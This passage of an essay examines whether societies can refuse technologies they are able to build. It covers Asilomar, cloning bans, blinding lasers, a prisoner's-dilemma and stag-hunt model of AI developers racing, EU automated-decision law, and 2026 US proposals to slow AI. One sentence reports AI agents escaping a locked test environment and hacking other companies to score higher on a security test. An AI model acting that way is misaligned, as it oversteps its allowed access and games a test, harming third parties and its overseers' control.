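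The change of direction after ALPAC's report is easier to trace, because the committee asked for less work on automatic translation and more on translators' tools and the study of language. Hutchins reports in *Machine Translation* that translation research revived in the 1980s with new approaches.

The delay caused by the funding cuts is hard to estimate. In 1960 the Air Force's best translation machine kept its dictionary on a glass disc ten inches wide and looked up about 30 words a second, according to the House Committee on Science and Astronautics. No amount of funding would have let researchers train a modern language model on it. Twenty years without much American money may therefore have delayed good translation by far less than twenty years. But people who might have discovered better methods earlier went into other fields, and nobody can measure the effect of losing them.

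### Limits of the evidence

Four cases are too few for a firm rule, and they are not a fair sample. People remember Bar-Hillel and Lighthill partly because funding fell after they wrote. Histories of the field are less likely to mention a critic whose warnings came just before a success. Historians also dispute the causes in most of these cases, as Olazaran does for neural networks.

The field also depended on very few funders. The three agencies that appointed ALPAC controlled nearly all the American money for machine translation, and one council had similar power over British AI, so a small committee that lost faith could do great damage. Companies and their customers now pay for most AI development, and no single committee could persuade them all to stop. But buyers of expert systems stopped because the products disappointed them, and today's funders might do the same if agents disappointed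 enough of them at once.

These critics all argued that machines would fail or that the research was poor value. None asked a government to stop the work because it might succeed, so what happened to their criticism is weak evidence of what would happen to a desirability objection.

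## Whether societies can refuse machines they are able to build

Biologists once voluntarily paused experiments they were able to do. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. Some of the experiments would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and others would have put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody had shown that these experiments were dangerous, only that they might be. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

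### Technologies held back

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the rules into guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 American regulators had approved human insulin made by bacteria. The objection had delayed the research a little and made scientists more careful.

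Restraint was fairly easy in this case. Few laboratories knew the technique, most of them depended on public money, and no company was losing sales. The scientists had asked for a pause with an obvious end. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board of residents studied them. The board recommended letting the work continue under slightly stricter rules, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

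Human reproductive cloning is a better example of lasting refusal. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within a year the Council of Europe opened a treaty banning the cloning of human beings as contrary to human dignity. Dozens of countries have passed their own bans, though the United States has no federal one. Nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned child, even though researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018.

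Practical obstacles, as well as concerns about dignity, held people back from cloning humans. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 reconstructed eggs, so anyone who tried the same with people would have expected many miscarriages and perhaps sick children. Few people want a clone, since infertile couples have other treatments. It took only one scientist to break a related ban on editing the genes of embryos that will become babies. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, which probably discouraged others.

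Governments banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. A 1995 protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently. The Red Cross had campaigned for the ban, arguing that deliberately blinding soldiers was needlessly cruel. The United States cancelled a laser of this kind in the month the protocol was adopted, and a Chinese company that had offered one for sale later stopped making it. But armies gave up very little, because they can still attack soldiers with other weapons and use lasers to dazzle people temporarily, guide bombs or destroy equipment.

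It is hard to say how typical such cases are. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from use. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that people delayed or abandoned a surprising number of promising technologies that many at the time had thought inevitable. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says still need much more analysis. The list is good evidence that a technology can seem inevitable when it isn't, but it can't show how often refusal works, because nobody has a matching list of technologies that went ahead despite objections. People may also have given up some of the listed technologies because they were too expensive or didn't work well, rather than because of moral objections.

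Restraint has failed most seriously when a government thought it would benefit from cheating in secret. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret programme for almost two decades after joining it.

### Two developers and the temptation to race

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each have to choose whether to hold back or race ahead. In the table, the first number is what the outcome is worth to A and the second is what it is worth to B. (The numbers are invented, and only their order matters until we come to odds and fines.)

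| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better to race whatever B does, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 4 each if both had held back.

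Now suppose that the winner of the race may lose control of what it has built, so racing alone is worth 3 instead of 5. Nothing else changes.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. A now wants to hold back if B does, but still wants to race if B races. A's best choice therefore depends on the probability, *p*, that B will hold back. Holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so holding back is better when *p* is more than one half.

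Verification helps in both games, but in different ways. In the stag hunt, inspectors only need to show each developer what the other is doing. Once A is fairly sure that B has slowed down, A has no reason to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would race even if it were certain that B was holding back, so inspectors need the power to punish. Suppose they catch a racing developer half the time and fine it 3, an average penalty of 1.5. Racing is then worth 3.5 if the other side holds back and −0.5 if it doesn't, and holding back is better in either case. If inspectors catch only one racer in four, the average penalty falls to 0.75 and racing alone is worth 4.25, which is again more than holding back would bring.

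The history of nuclear testing shows how much a ban depends on whether violations can be detected. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union started again in 1961. In 1963 the three agreed to ban tests in the air, under water and in space, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, because they could not agree on inspections.

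AI developers are somewhere in between. Satellites can detect a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Their leaders' statements seem to fit the stag hunt better, though they are compatible with both games. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as supporting a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma could honestly say the same, since it also prefers a joint pause (4) to a race (1). Interviews can't establish which game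 applies, because the games differ in what a developer would do once its rivals had slowed and nobody was watching.

### European law on automated decisions

Competition matters less when a law limits how people use a machine rather than whether anyone builds it. A bank in Germany, for example, has to follow the same rules as its German rivals. In 1978 France barred its courts from basing a judgement of a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. A broader version became Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018.

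Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has large exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if a contract requires it or the person explicitly agrees, but must then let them state their case to a human and contest the result. A national law may also authorise automated decisions if it protects people's interests. Article 22 is meant partly to prevent unfair mistakes and partly to give people a hearing, which seems to be what they are owed if the argument from dignity is right.

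The SCHUFA ruling of 2023 made this right harder for companies to avoid by treating some credit scores as decisions. In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who couldn't get a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It found that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. The two rulings changed how companies can use credit scores but did not stop credit scoring. Companies can still use scores if they add a real human review or meet the conditions for doing without one.

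The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further in a few provisions. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned some uses, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a personality profile. For "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit and access to public benefits, it requires human oversight. Developers must design these systems so that a supervisor can understand their limits, stay aware of her own tendency to trust them too much, disregard their output and stop them. The Act's stated reason is danger to health, safety and fundamental rights.

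The oversight rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and businesses had complained about the burden. A parliament can therefore pass a law because it considers some uses of machines undesirable, and still hesitate to apply it when companies have to comply. The ban on predicting crimes from personality, a practice few companies depended on, took effect on time.

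### Talks on autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not cover military systems. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers, and all three main objections have come up there. Some states and campaigners say that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity. In 2019 the states taking part agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Others fear that the weapons will attack the wrong people or start a war by accident.

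Many states support some kind of limit on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that led to more talks in New York. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. The group meeting in Geneva worked on a draft that would ban weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest, and was due to report to a conference in November 2026. But the convention works by consensus, so one state can block a treaty, and Russia and the United States have resisted a binding one. By early December 2026, after twelve years of talks, there was no treaty.

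Blinding lasers were much easier to ban than autonomous weapons would be. They were a single type of device with one cruel purpose, and armies could fight just as well without them. Autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to almost any weapon, often with new software. An inspector who looks at a drone can't tell whether a person approves each attack, and the drone's owner could change that overnight. An army that keeps a person in control may also lose to one that does not, for example when jamming cuts the radio link to the operator. These differences make autonomous weapons look much more like a prisoner's dilemma.

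Refusals by technology workers and companies have run into the same difficulty, because a company can withhold its own models but can't stop its rivals from supplying theirs. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract end and promised not to build AI for weapons, but other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped the promise. When Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter urging their employers to refuse these uses too. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept the arrangement Anthropic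 had rejected.

### American proposals to slow or ban advanced AI

In 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and industry figures, including Elon Musk, asked AI companies to pause their most advanced work for at least six months, but none of the leading companies did. By 2026 many of the people who built the systems had joined those asking. On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,200 soon signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a security test. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training.

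The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes their reasoning that every company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow" and that the means of slowing everyone together do not yet exist. In terms of the two games, they wanted someone to build the verification tools before anyone had to choose. The request is modest, but every agreement that depends on verification would need those tools.

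Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, list its main provisions:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence;
- a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules;
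- up to 20 years in prison for people who break the law, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies;
- a US policy of seeking agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere in the world.

The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. This would cover human-level AI, although the bill's title suggests something far beyond it. Because the definition concerns performance, a court could apply it without deciding whether a machine has a mind. The sponsors proposed the bill because they consider superintelligence dangerous. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Sanders said that a machine smarter than people might act outside their control.

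The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that, according to the sponsors' press release, today's models already have that ability. If so, companies would break the law merely by possessing models they already sell. Sanders and Casar might not mind, since they want to stop advanced development, but a temporary pause is very different from a permanent ban on existing products. This is a stronger objection to the bill's drafting than to its aim. Fortune considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" to stop AI from building better AI without limit, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

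Amodei takes a middle position. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written in September, argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), written in November, outlines a law to do this. It calls for risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's. It also calls for government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company produced such a model every six months, the wait would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months.

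He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. Verification might weaken the first reason, which is about competition, but the other two would still apply if every rival could be trusted.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would benefit from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds it too weak. Amodei hopes a leading company with good safety practices will push others to copy them, but Mowshowitz answers that a leading company also pushes others to go faster, and that even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate".

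The political scientist Dave Karpf had objected to the September essay on different grounds, arguing that a company's moral concerns and financial interests can't be relied on to agree. He noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also rejects Amodei's comparison between evaluators inside AI companies and bank regulators, because banks obey their regulators for fear of serious government penalties. He is right that watching is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma. The November plan partly answers him because it would let the government stop a training run, but Congress would have to grant that power.

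So far the White House prefers voluntary promises. In late September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, though Amodei welcomed a new hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). Some senators want to go further, with a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

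Money is a further obstacle, because refusing AI would put far more of it at risk than refusing blinding lasers or human reproductive cloning did. According to Axios, roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, so a politician who slowed the industry might also shrink her voters' pensions.

| Measure | Main reason given | Effect by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
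| Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling | Dignity, as a right to a hearing; unfair errors | Redirects automated decisions towards review and explanation |
| EU AI Act | Danger to safety and rights | Closes a few uses; oversight rules for many others postponed |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Dignity, responsibility and danger | No treaty |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Danger | None; it would halt the most advanced development |
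| *Pacing the Frontier* | Danger | More political support for slowing, but no tools yet |
| Amodei's proposals | Danger | Voluntary steps at Anthropic; a law would slow development |

The proposals aimed at the whole field all rest on danger, probably because the risk that people may lose control of a machine is a reason to stop its makers from building it at all. Someone who thinks it degrading for a machine to sentence a defendant has a reason to keep it out of court, but not to stop anyone from using it to design bridges. Arguments about dignity and responsibility are therefore best suited to banning particular uses, and these bans are easier to achieve because a country can usually impose them at home without its rivals' agreement. Danger can also lead to a ban on a particular use very quickly, as it did in November 2026, when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

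### What the public will accept

The public can refuse machines without a treaty, because customers can decline to buy them and voters can punish politicians. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies of attitudes to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People preferred a human to decide, even when they learned that the machine's decision had turned out well. Their aversion was linked to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. People were more accepting of machines that only gave advice, or that seemed more expert or more capable of feeling, but none of these changes easily removed the aversion.

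This suggests another way that objections to the possibility of machine thought could affect development. Patients who agree with Searle may refuse to be judged by a machine they believe understands nothing, however good its results, and the hospital may then decide not to buy it. But this aversion could also weaken. Bigman and Gray asked about imaginary machines, years before most people had talked to one that seemed to understand them. Companies that make their agents sound warm and thoughtful may be reducing the aversion without answering any of the arguments behind it.

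More recent polls measure worry about AI in general. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64 per cent of American adults polled took that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 per cent thought development too slow. Such agreement is unusual in American politics and may explain why Casar hopes for Republican votes. The poll does not show majority support for a ban, since people can think AI is developing too fast without wanting development to stop. It also does not show that customers will leave AI companies. A woman who thinks AI is developing too fast will slow it very little by cancelling her own subscription, and she may need it to keep up at work. She is in much the same position as developer A, and would probably find it easier to vote for a rule that bound everyone than to stop on her own.
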